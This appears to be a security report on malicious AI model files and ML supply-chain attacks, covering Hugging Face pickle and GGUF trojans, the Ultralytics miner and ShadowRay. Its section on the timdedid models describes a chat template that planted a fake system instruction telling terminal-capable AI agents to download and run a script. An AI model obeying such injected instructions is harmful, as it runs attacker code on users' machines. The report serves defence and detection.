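The fake OpenAI repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nonetheless reported that the malware had gone out to more than 240,000 computers. The number of victims is unknown but was probably far lower.

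The fake Qwen2 model's 108 downloads should also be interpreted with caution, although there is no sign that the count was inflated. Some may have come from security companies scanning new uploads, from the uploader's own tests, or from automatic copying. The Chinese financial company Ant Group, for example, kept a mirror of Hugging Face, on which Zhao and colleagues checked more than 700,000 models.

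This model could infect a machine only if someone loaded the file without PyTorch's restriction, the machine had a suitable shell and permission to connect out, and the attacker's server was listening. No published report on the baller, nullifAI, Rapid7 or spring 2026 models identifies a confirmed victim, although a quiet break-in might well go unreported.

### How common pickle and malicious models are

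Pickle is still widespread on Hugging Face. *PickleBall* studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model in March 2025. The repositories with pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. This total overstates the exposure, because 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users may have fetched only the safer files. Repositories with only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, had over 400 million downloads a month, a better measure of how often users had no alternative.

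Malicious models are rare by comparison. Zhao and colleagues and Ali and Case checked large samples. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) also checked a large sample, by running the models and watching what they did. The last column of the table shows the number of models examined for each one flagged.

| Study | What it examined on Hugging Face | What it flagged | Rate |
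|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 model repositories of all kinds, up to July 2024 | 91 as malicious, including some researchers' tests | 1 in 7,800 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 as suspicious | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 as malicious, two of them "real-world malware" | 1 in 2,600 |

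These rates aren't comparable, so they don't show that the problem tripled in two years. The 2024 total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, while the 2025 rate covers only file types that can carry code. Zhao and colleagues saw malicious uploads increase in the first half of 2024, but the hub was also growing fast, from about 760,000 models that July to more than 1.8 million by the time of the *PickleBall* study.

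Studies also differ in what they count as malicious. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted a model as malicious if it did anything dangerous, such as opening a network connection or running a command, though many libraries do these things for good reasons. The rate in spring 2026 was about one in 50,000 if we count only the two samples that Ali and Case call real-world malware.

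Counts of malicious models can also be too low. The scanners ModelScan and PickleScan detected only 29% and 56% of the 41 models that Ali and Case found. Ali and Case's method only detects payloads that run on their test machine, so it missed four of the 84 *PickleBall* files that needed Windows. They also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two smaller hubs, and found no malicious ones.

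### Whether any of these models mined

None of the models in these reports contained a miner, although at least two of the three large searches in the table looked for them. Zhao and colleagues say their tool could detect cryptojacking, but the main categories they report are remote control, data theft and researchers' tests. Ali and Case used seven patterns to detect mining, including the steady exchange of messages between a miner and its pool, but neither of the samples they call real-world malware was a miner.

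Most models ran only briefly, with a median of 12.3 seconds per analysis, so the analyses could have missed a miner that waited before starting. An attacker with a reverse shell on a GPU server could also have installed a miner later by typing a few commands, and the model file would have contained no trace of it.

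## The poisoned GGUF models of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five used GGUF, a format that contains no pickle. The account Mir2k published two models with a Windows program behind the weights, and the program included a Monero miner. The account timdedid published three copies of a model whose chat template was written to make AI agents download and run a script.

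Loading the models did not trigger either attack. The Mir2k attack needed a person to paste a command into a terminal, and the timdedid attack needed an agent that could run commands on its own.

### Why GGUF programs ignore appended data

A GGUF file starts with a header and a table of settings, which usually includes the chat template. A second table lists the model's tensors, or blocks of weights, with their sizes and positions. The weights come last. A program such as llama.cpp uses the second table to find each block, so it doesn't need to read anything beyond the final one.

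Suppose the weights begin at byte 16,000 and the last block ends 5,000,000 bytes later, so the model ends at byte 5,016,000. If someone adds the twelve characters "hello world!" after that point, the file grows by twelve bytes, but the model works exactly as before because no program reads the added text. The safetensors loader would reject such a file because it requires the weights to fill the file exactly.

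Mir2k added an 11.47 MB program. One of the two models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB at four bits each, so the program would have made the file only roughly 0.25% larger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. Hugging Face's own malware scan probably never examined the nine-billion-weight model, because the company's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB, according to Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

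Defenders can find the hidden program by comparing the file's length with its tensor table, which shows where the model should end. A file that continues for megabytes past that point is suspicious whatever the extra bytes contain.

### How a template makes the model offer a command

A language model receives a conversation as one long text. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that chat models are trained on text in a fixed layout, with markers at the start and end of each speaker's turn. The markers differ between model families, so each model comes with a template that produces the right layout.

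The template is a small program in Jinja2, a language for filling in text. It can loop over the messages, test conditions and add text of its own. The software running the model applies the template before every reply, and the chat window normally shows only the user's messages and the model's replies.

A harmless alteration might add a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "Begin every answer with the word Hello." A user who asks for a soup recipe would get "Hello" and then the recipe. The weights would be unchanged, and the user would see no explanation for the greeting on the screen.

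Mir2k's altered template worked the same way, but it instructed the model to output a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. The recipe, or whatever else the user had asked for, followed as usual. If the user ran the line in a terminal, PowerShell would find the model file on the disk, extract the hidden program from the end of the file and start it.

Both parts of this method were already known. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and researchers had hidden malware inside model weights as early as 2021. Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining an appended program with a template changed days later.

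### Whether reading the template was enough

Press accounts disagree about what set off the malware. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of an article by the Japanese news site Gigazine, reports that the malware runs once an AI program reads the changed template. ThreatRoundup and Cornelißen write that loading the model is not enough and that the user must run the printed line.

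Düzgün's own report supports ThreatRoundup and Cornelißen. He describes the line as one that "a user may copy and run", and he explains why the template could not have run it alone. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, process templates in a restricted engine with no access to Python or the operating system, so the template can only add text to the model's input. An agent that automatically runs commands from the model's output could run the line without the user, but an ordinary chat program would only display it.

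The reported upload dates also differ. HeadTopics gives 14 and 16 November, while Cornelißen and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) both give 22 and 24 November. The later dates are almost certainly right, because Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that Mir2k opened the account only on 22 November.

Both files contained the Windows program from the start, but their templates were clean until 26 November. Mir2k then changed the templates twice, about nine hours apart. The first version of the command looked for the model in one fixed download folder. The second searched the user's whole profile, presumably because the attacker had realised that many people keep their models elsewhere.

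It isn't clear what the attacker gained by waiting. Changing a template on Hugging Face does not alter copies already downloaded, so early users had the hidden program without the line that starts it. The delay may have made the files look harmless to anyone who inspected the templates in the first few days. Mir2k also seems to have been planning further ahead, because the account held twelve empty repositories named after expected models such as "Qwen4-27B".

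### The program and its miner

The hidden program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control the machine and watch its user. According to Cornelißen, it can read passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, but not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, MetaMask and Phantom, and can record keystrokes, the clipboard, the screen and the webcam.

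Ollie uses Tor as its command channel, which passes traffic through several relays so that neither end sees the other's address. The attacker's server is reachable only through Tor, so investigators have no ordinary server address to block or trace. Faisal reports that the bundled Tor software makes up about 10.25 MB of the program's 11.47 MB.

When the computer is idle, ollie can mine Monero, also over Tor. ThreatRoundup says the miner uses RandomX, so it is suited to the CPU. A victim who runs models on a local graphics card would probably lose CPU time and electricity rather than GPU time. Mining only when the computer is idle also makes the slowdown harder to notice.

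These abilities are known from static analysis, reading a program without running it. The published accounts give no hash rate, wallet balance or observed mining session. Unlike the reverse-shell models of 2024 to 2026, this code contains a miner, but there is no evidence that it earned anything. Mining looks like a sideline for this attacker, since a stolen wallet could be worth more than months of mining on a home computer.

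Removing ollie takes some care because a scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes and it marks its own process as critical to Windows, so ending the process crashes the machine. Cornelißen advises disconnecting the computer from the network first and changing passwords from a clean device. If ollie has run, he recommends preserving any evidence and then reinstalling the system.

### The models aimed at agents

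The account timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and marketed them to people who work in security. These files had no appended program. When a user's message contained the common phrase "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with terminal access to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

The user does not have to copy anything, so this method could work unnoticed where Mir2k's would not. It still depends on the model following the instruction and the agent having permission to run the command. A model this small may not use tools reliably, in which case some attempts would have failed. An agent that asks for approval before each command would also have shown the user a very odd command.

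Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the attack knows whether it would have installed a miner, a password stealer or something else.

One of the three models was also in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Cornelißen found it still available there on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. He did not download the model, but the digital fingerprint that Ollama listed for it matched the one Düzgün had published. This is useful independent evidence, because most press accounts only repeat Düzgün's findings.

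### What the download counts mean

By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of them and the three timdedid copies for 482. Faisal cites an independent check that put the total at 2,807 on 28 November. The copy on Ollama showed another 173 downloads.

None of these figures measures infections, and nobody has published one that does. The title of Düzgün's report describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün writes in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

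Many downloads also came too early to include the full trap. The total was 1,502 when Düzgün scanned the hub on 26 November, and Local Model Watch reports that almost all of the next day's increase came from the Mir2k models. So about half of the Mir2k downloads up to 27 November must have happened before the scan, and most of those probably had a clean template. Copies with a clean template would never print the command, but they still contain the trojan and their owners should remove them.

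Among people who got the altered template, only Windows users who ran the PowerShell command could have been infected. Some would have been suspicious because the command appeared at the start of a soup recipe. But criminals use the same trick widely, which suggests that it works often enough. In the last days of November, another group created thousands of pages on Hugging Face and GitHub for fake game cheats. The pages led visitors to a site that told them to paste a command into Windows, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

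### GGUF Radar

Düzgün published the report alongside GGUF Radar, a free tool that examines a file's template and structure without running the model and flags suspicious instructions and hidden data. It can also build a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

The tool can check a GGUF file on Hugging Face by downloading only the beginning, where the template is, and the end, where any appended data would be. This made the original search practical, because Hugging Face held 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan extracted 572,184 templates. Düzgün then checked the findings by hand and removed security tests and research samples, which left the five.

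Cornelißen had not tested the tool and noted that its code had been public only since 27 November. He recommends reading the code first and running it in isolation, and warns that a clean result does not make an unknown source trustworthy. Düzgün's laboratory tests found other places in a GGUF file that can hold hidden data, so checking only the end is not enough.

The template is easier to deal with. Pillar Security observes that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that matters for security. Reading the template inside the downloaded file is important, because the company has also shown that a repository page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Users of llama.cpp and Ollama can also supply a template they have checked themselves, which overrides the one in the file.

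### A template that could run code by itself

Two years earlier, reading a model's chat template was enough to run shell commands in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Because of a flaw, CVE-2024-34359, the library processed templates with the full Python version of Jinja2 and no sandbox. Python values are linked to the language's internals, so a template could follow those links from an ordinary value to a function that runs shell commands.

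A malicious template could therefore run a command when someone loaded the GGUF file, even if the model never generated any text. JFrog confirms this for any program that processes templates without a sandbox. The library's developers fixed the flaw by processing templates in a sandbox that blocks those links.

Files that target the flaw are still on Hugging Face. A template scanner's description on PyPI, Python's public package index, reports 28 repositories with dangerous templates. Of these, 24 contained code for this kind of attack, and four were tests or research samples that manipulated the model's answers. The 24 should do nothing in an updated library. The count comes from the tool's own developers and is not directly comparable with Düzgün's five, because he excluded tests and research samples.

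The program that reads a GGUF file can also have faults. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an error in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that let a number grow too large for the space reserved for it. The program could then read or write outside its proper memory, which sometimes allows an attacker to run code. The developers have fixed this error too. The weights in a GGUF file are only numbers, but the chat template is an executable program, so users need up-to-date software that restricts what the template can do and reads the rest of the file safely.

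### Scripts beside the weights

Some models also need Python files from their repository. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` in Transformers lets the library download and import those files. If one of them begins with `print("hello")`, "hello" appears while the model loads.

The setting is off by default and is supposed to make users stop and think. But a model that needs the code won't load until the setting is on, so people who want the model tend to switch it on. The setting's name is accurate, because the user is trusting the code's author as much as the author of any other program they install. The faults that Underhill and CERT/CC described in 2026 weakened even this protection, because they affected users who had not given permission.

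A repository's owner can also replace the Python files later, as Mir2k did with its templates. Transformers lets users specify an exact version of the repository, so a team can review the code once and keep loading that version. If the team loads the latest version each time, it may run code it hasn't reviewed.

The fake OpenAI "privacy-filter" repository of May 2026 did not depend on this setting, because visitors ran its script themselves. HiddenLayer says the script was named loader.py, so visitors could easily have mistaken it for the code that loads the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* counts six stages between the first script and the final password stealer, which also took Discord and Telegram logins. The repository had instructions for Windows, Linux and macOS, but the malware was for Windows.

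The uploader was very probably a criminal. The Hacker News (2026) connects the attack to a control server that had earlier distributed a malicious package for JavaScript developers, which installed a remote access trojan called ValleyRAT. A researcher testing Hugging Face's defences would have no obvious reason to use such a server.

Neither checking the format of the weights nor scanning only the model files would have stopped this attack. People who download models often expect to run a few lines of setup code, and the attacker relied on this.

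### What would carry over to a GPU server

The Mir2k and privacy-filter attacks installed Windows programs, and timdedid's template called for PowerShell. Most GPU servers run Linux, where these payloads would fail. The methods depend less on Windows, although some suit a server better than others.

Mir2k's method would probably work badly on GPU servers. An attacker could append a Linux program to a model just as easily, but someone would still have to run the command on the machine that stores the file. Users of a hosted model usually chat with it from their own computers, so a command they pasted there would not find the model file. An administrator testing the model directly on the server would be at greater risk, because the file and the terminal are on the same machine.

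The timdedid method would adapt more easily. Its command fetches a script from the internet, so the model file's location doesn't matter. The method needs an agent that can run commands, and those commands run wherever the agent's tools do. Promptfoo lists vLLM and SGLang, which often serve models from GPU servers, among the programs that can apply a poisoned template, but it relies on published research and has not repeated the tests. Safetensors models also have templates, usually in a separate file, so switching weight formats would not remove this risk.

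If an agent on a GPU server followed such an instruction, the script could install a miner with the agent's permissions. Denying the agent a terminal, or confining its terminal to a restricted container, would limit the damage. Outbound filtering could block the download and stop a program like ollie from reaching Tor.

Python code loaded through `trust_remote_code` needs no adapting, since Python runs on Linux and the code runs directly in the process that loads the model. The same was true of the llama-cpp-python flaw before it was fixed. On a server, both are more serious than a printed command because they don't need a user to paste anything or an agent to follow instructions.

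A Linux server could store one of the Mir2k models without being affected, and someone could later copy it to a Windows laptop. Cornelißen recommends searching model caches and internal model collections as well as desktops.

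## The Ultralytics package that installed a miner, December 2024

In December 2024 an attacker published four altered releases of Ultralytics, a Python library, and three of them installed the cryptocurrency miner XMRig. Ultralytics runs the YOLO models, which find and label objects in images, and many other AI programs depend on it and install it automatically. The miner was in the packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where Python's installer gets its libraries, but not in the project's reviewed source code on GitHub.

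According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker got in through the automated system that turned Ultralytics' source code into a package and didn't use any security flaw in PyPI.

### From a branch name to a release

Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's routine jobs on temporary machines. One job tidied the formatting of proposed code changes, and another built new releases and published them on PyPI. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change (a pull request), so the formatting job handled code from strangers. It also had access to the project's passwords and keys, because the developers had used a setting that grants this.

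The job was vulnerable because it used the name of a contributor's branch, the separate copy of the code that holds a proposed change, in a shell command. GitHub inserted the name before the shell read the command, so the shell would also run a command contained in the name, such as one to print "hello". *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) shows that putting quotation marks around the name doesn't help, because the name can contain its own quotation marks.

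The project had fixed this kind of flaw before. Security researcher Adnan Khan had reported it in Ultralytics' shared build code, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`* records his advice to pass the name in a form that the shell treats as data. The developers released a fix on 14 August 2024. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a change they made ten days later reintroduced the flaw.

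On 4 December an account called openimbot opened two pull requests with commands in their branch names. The attacker soon deleted the script that these commands ran, but GitGuardian, a company that searches GitHub for leaked passwords, had saved it. The script was a copy of a demonstration that Khan had published. It searched the build machine's memory for keys, including one for the project's build cache, and sent them to the attacker.

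A build cache keeps downloaded packages so that each job doesn't have to fetch them again. The formatting job wasn't meant to publish releases, but its key allowed changes to the cache, and the release job took files from there. The attacker put altered files in the cache, which added the mining code while the release job built the package.

The attacker also had to start a release. Woodruff thinks the attacker took over the project's bot account with another stolen key, removed a check that let only the chief executive, Glenn Jocher, publish, and then triggered the release job. GitGuardian writes that the attackers did not directly use their ability to change the repository, which doesn't quite fit with the removal of that check. But they did not add the miner to the library's own code in the repository, where a reviewer could have seen it. The first malicious package appeared less than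 80 minutes after the first of the two pull requests.

### Four versions in three days

The times below come from Snyk and are in UTC.

| Version | Published | Removed | Time available | How it reached PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Release job with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Release job with a poisoned cache |
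| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload with an old key |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload with an old key |

Version 8.3.42 was meant to be the fix, but it contained the same malicious code, so people who upgraded quickly to get away from the miner received it again. ReversingLabs explains that the developers had not properly located the compromise. Checking the source would not have helped them, because the source was clean.

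The next two versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, were clean. But the attacker had also stolen a permanent PyPI key that the project no longer needed but had never cancelled. The key let the attacker upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, without going through GitHub. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that Khan said Ultralytics should have replaced every secret immediately after the first attack.

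Some vulnerability databases can mislead users about which versions were affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), which contains the project's advisory, also lists versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found no malicious payload in either.

### What ran on users' machines

In versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the payload was in the code that creates a YOLO model, so the miner started when a user created a model, not when they installed the package. The code checked the operating system and processor, downloaded a version of XMRig for Linux or macOS, and started it in the background. It then deleted the downloaded file. The miner kept running because a running program doesn't need its file on disk, but a later search of the disk wouldn't find the file.

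The attacker named the function that launched the miner "safe_run" and added a comment saying that it ran files safely. The function would not have looked out of place next to the library's real download function to someone skimming the code.

The second pair of versions ran their payloads as soon as a program imported the library. Version 8.3.45 sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, including any passwords or keys in them, and a list of files in the current folder. Version 8.3.46 went back to mining, this time only on Linux. Schulz and colleagues think the attacker used version 8.3.45 to find out what kinds of machines were running the library.

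The theft in 8.3.45 was arguably more serious than the mining, but the project's advisory mentions only the miner. The severity score in OSV is also calculated as if no confidential information was lost. Deleting the package is not enough, so anyone who ran 8.3.45 should also replace the keys that were on the machine.

### How users noticed

The first known warning came from Google Colab, an online service for running Python programs that automatically checks for signs of mining. Within three hours of the first release, a user complained that Colab had blocked their account. At 05:34 the next morning, a developer called metrizable reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. Other users saw their processors running at 100%.

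Many affected people never chose to install Ultralytics. Some used ComfyUI, an image-generation program, with an extension that depended on the library. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* says the first alert concerned this extension, but Snyk's timeline puts that report one minute after metrizable's and almost six hours after the Colab complaint.

The miner was easy to notice because it used so much CPU time. A payload that only copied keys would not have caused such complaints, and Gooding quotes Woodruff calling Ultralytics "very lucky" to get a miner. Even so, version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half hours after metrizable's report, and the last two versions stayed for six hours after Khan's public warning. PyPI said it was working on a quarantine that would block suspicious releases while a person investigated.

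### Downloads and victims

The figure of about 60 million downloads often cited in accounts of the attack covers every version of Ultralytics since the project began. pepy.tech's *ultralytics* put that total at 230 million by November 2026, including downloads by automated build machines. Mirrors and scripts distort PyPI's counts much as they do Hugging Face's, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Wiz found the library in 10% of cloud environments, but this also covers all versions.

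Version 8.3.45 left better evidence of who ran it. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free public service that kept the first 100 messages for each address, and Schulz and colleagues could read them. The Linux address reached that limit in 43 seconds. Each run sent two messages, so the messages came from about 50 runs, of which 44 appear to have been on GitHub Actions, four on Amazon's SageMaker and two on Google Colab. On macOS, all the recorded runs appear to have been on GitHub Actions.

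Most of these early "victims" were therefore temporary machines that build and test software, often unattended. They would have been poor places to mine because they shut down when the job ends. Their environment variables could still have been valuable, since build machines often hold keys for publishing other software. The Ultralytics attack itself had started with keys from a build machine.

The main analyses of the Ultralytics attack don't include a download count for the four malicious versions, though it should be possible to get one from PyPI's public download records. After attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in March 2026, Daniel Hnyk used those records to find that two malicious versions had been downloaded 46,996 times in 46 minutes (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). A download count for Ultralytics would not equal the number of victims, because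 people who installed 8.3.41 but never created a model did not start the miner.

### What the signed build record showed

Three weeks before the attack, PyPI (2024) introduced attestations, which are signed records of where a package came from. An attestation contains a digital fingerprint of the package file and identifies the GitHub job that published it. If someone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Ultralytics, like other projects that published from GitHub in the recommended way, got attestations automatically.

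The first two malicious packages had valid attestations, which correctly recorded that Ultralytics' own release job had published them. The attacker's code entered the package before the job signed it. Jocher said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", but Woodruff, whose company helped build the signing system, replied that nothing had been bypassed.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* claims only that an attestation protects against changes after the build and lets users see when a project's publisher changes. It does not address whether the build machine was clean. Khan points out that users can read a build job's instructions and decide whether they look safe, but can't inspect the job's cache.

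Investigators could still tell from the record that the first two packages had come from the release job and not from a stolen PyPI key. Since the source was clean, the malicious code must have entered during the build. The signed times and source references supported the theory of a poisoned cache.

Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestation from the project's usual release job. An installer that required one would have rejected them, although it would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Users' tools did not yet make this check, and few packages could have passed it. Gooding reports that only 9% of the 360 most downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release.

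In May 2026, an attacker exploited the same weakness on a larger scale to compromise TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, the attacker again used a malicious pull request and a poisoned cache. This time the code in the cache also stole the release job's temporary publishing key. The attacker published 84 malicious packages, all with attestations that pointed to the correct project and release job.

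### The weights were clean

The attacker changed the Ultralytics library, not the models, so the title of TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* is misleading. A user could have loaded the same trusted weights as the week before and started a miner. Neither saving the weights as safetensors nor using PyTorch's restricted loading would have prevented this, because the payload was in ordinary Python code outside the model file.

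Scanning the weights would have found nothing connected with the attack. A user noticed that scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models, and some people took this as a sign that the models were malicious too. Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings and found that they were false alarms, triggered by a common Python function that the models used legitimately to find part of their own code.

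### What would have helped

Users could have avoided the attack by pinning, which means telling the installer to use an exact version instead of the newest. A program pinned to 8.3.40 would have been safe throughout. PyPI recommends also adding the file's fingerprint, so that the installer rejects a different file with the same version number. The pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, or a ComfyUI user could pin ComfyUI and still get the latest Ultralytics. Many packages lack such pins. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in 2026, 88% had no pin that would have kept out LiteLLM's malicious versions.

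A pinned version eventually needs an upgrade, and waiting before upgrading would also have avoided the malicious releases. None of the four versions was available for more than 12 and a half hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked them all. A week's wait would allow for problems that take longer to find. Delaying upgrades delays security fixes too, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. Waiting also relies on somebody else noticing the problem first, which may take much longer if the payload is harder to detect than a miner.

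The project could have prevented the attack by keeping outsiders' contributions away from its secrets and its release process. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid the setting that gave the formatting job its access, avoid sharing caches with release jobs, and revoke old keys. The release notes for Ultralytics 8.3.48, *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*, describe splitting publication into checking, building, publishing and notification stages. This can keep the publishing key away from the code that builds the package. A poisoned cache could still alter the package during the build, so the build stage also needs files that outsiders can't change.

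Outbound filtering on users' machines could have limited the damage from all four versions. A filter might have allowed the download, as with the malware stored on Hugging Face, because 8.3.46 fetched XMRig from the miner's official GitHub page. But it would have stopped the miner from connecting to its mining pool and 8.3.45 from sending out the stolen keys.

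## Mining on exposed Ray clusters, 2023 to 2025

From September 2023, attackers broke into AI servers running Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. The servers' operators had left Ray's control interface open to the internet, so the attackers could run code directly, whereas the Ultralytics attacker had to wait for people to install a compromised package. They installed miners, opened reverse shells and copied passwords. Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, discovered the campaign and named it ShadowRay.

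### How Ray runs a job

Large AI models need more memory and processing power than one machine has, so companies link many machines into a cluster. Ray is open-source software that divides a program into tasks, sends each task to a machine (a node) with free processors or GPUs, and collects the results. Its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. The PyTorch Foundation took over hosting the project in October 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2025).

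A user starts work by submitting a job to Ray's Jobs API, which has the same network address as the web dashboard. The job contains a command, which Ray runs with the permissions of the account Ray runs under. For example, the command `echo hello` writes "hello" to the job's log. More often, the command starts a training program, which then requests processors and GPUs from Ray.

Ray runs commands without distinguishing between "a tuning experiment" and "a rootkit install", according to *Security*, the project's guidance for operators. Ray also sends Python objects between nodes using a version of pickle, so the risk described earlier for model files applies to its network traffic too. Until November 2025, Ray had no password check of its own, and anyone who could reach the interface could submit a job.

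### Why Ray's makers dispute the flaw

NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Ray that lets a remote attacker run code, and marks it "disputed". It was one of five flaws that security researchers had reported, and Anyscale fixed the other four.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the fifth CVE is neither a flaw nor a bug, because Ray is meant to run the code that users submit. Operators are supposed to put the whole cluster behind a network boundary that blocks outsiders. Anyscale had considered adding a password check but feared that users would rely on it and neglect the boundary. It still promised to add one in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

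Oligo Security replied that the usual ways of installing Ray led people to break this rule. Many ready-made templates set the dashboard to accept connections from every network the machine was on, and Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged the same setting. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

The "disputed" label also did some harm, because many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws. Tools that did report the flaw had no fix to recommend. GitLab's advisory database lists every Ray version up to 2.49.2 as affected and gives no solution. The NVD entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which could mislead someone running a later version into thinking it is unaffected.

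Anyscale is right that running submitted code is not a bug in itself. A remote login service also runs whatever its users type, but it first checks who they are. Ray left that check to operators, many of whom were AI specialists with little security training, and it was predictable that some would forget it.

### When Ray added authentication

After the first ShadowRay report, Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a tool that tests whether an outside computer can reach Ray's ports. The tool can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards a different outside port to Ray. It can also give a warning when strangers can't submit jobs, because it doesn't check which program is listening or whether that program requires a password.

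Ray 2.52.0 added authentication on 26 November 2025, two years after Anyscale promised it and eight days after Oligo's second report. When enabled, it requires every node and every user's program to present a token, which is a shared secret. The feature was off by default. Ray's *Token Authentication* gives the default as "disabled", and Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, called the feature "opt-in", although Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, had called it "opt-out".

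The security company VulnCheck registered the weak default as a separate flaw on the day of the release. Six days later, it withdrew the CVE number under the CVE Program's dispute policy. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives the reasons: the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the entry overlapped with the older one.

Ray is gradually making token authentication the default, according to its current documentation. Version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine, but only warns operators who start a cluster from the command line without a token. From version 2.61, Ray refuses to start such a cluster unless the operator explicitly turns authentication off. Anyscale has therefore largely accepted its critics' practical point, though its old worry still has some force. The token never expires and travels over an unencrypted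 web connection, so operators still need the network boundary.

A network boundary alone doesn't protect older versions of Ray. Saglam describes a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious web page submit a job to Ray running on the computer of anyone who visited the page in Firefox or Safari. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and requiring an authentication token would also have blocked the attack. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

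### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

The oldest reverse shell that Oligo Security found on a Ray cluster dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the vulnerability database published its entry. The first miner the company noticed was installed on 21 February 2024. By its report in March, it had found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which already contained miners or reverse shells.

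The miners included NBMiner, which mines on GPUs, and several copies of XMRig, some of which ran only in memory. Some copies of XMRig mined Zephyr, a smaller coin that uses Monero's CPU-friendly algorithm. Oligo writes that the attackers mined on the nodes' GPUs, which is consistent with the presence of NBMiner, but the XMRig miners probably used the CPUs.

Oligo found that the clusters also gave attackers access to database passwords, login keys for other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and several cloud services. Some Hugging Face tokens allowed whoever held them to replace a company's published models, so a thief could have used a Ray cluster to spread the kind of model file described earlier. Oligo has more limited evidence that attackers stole these secrets, though the job histories show that they read files of scrambled passwords.

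### How the 2025 attackers spread

*ShadowRay 2.0*, by Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), described a new campaign in which different attackers used the same open interface. The campaign may have begun in September 2024. One group, calling itself IronErn440, kept its scripts on the code-hosting site GitLab and later on GitHub.

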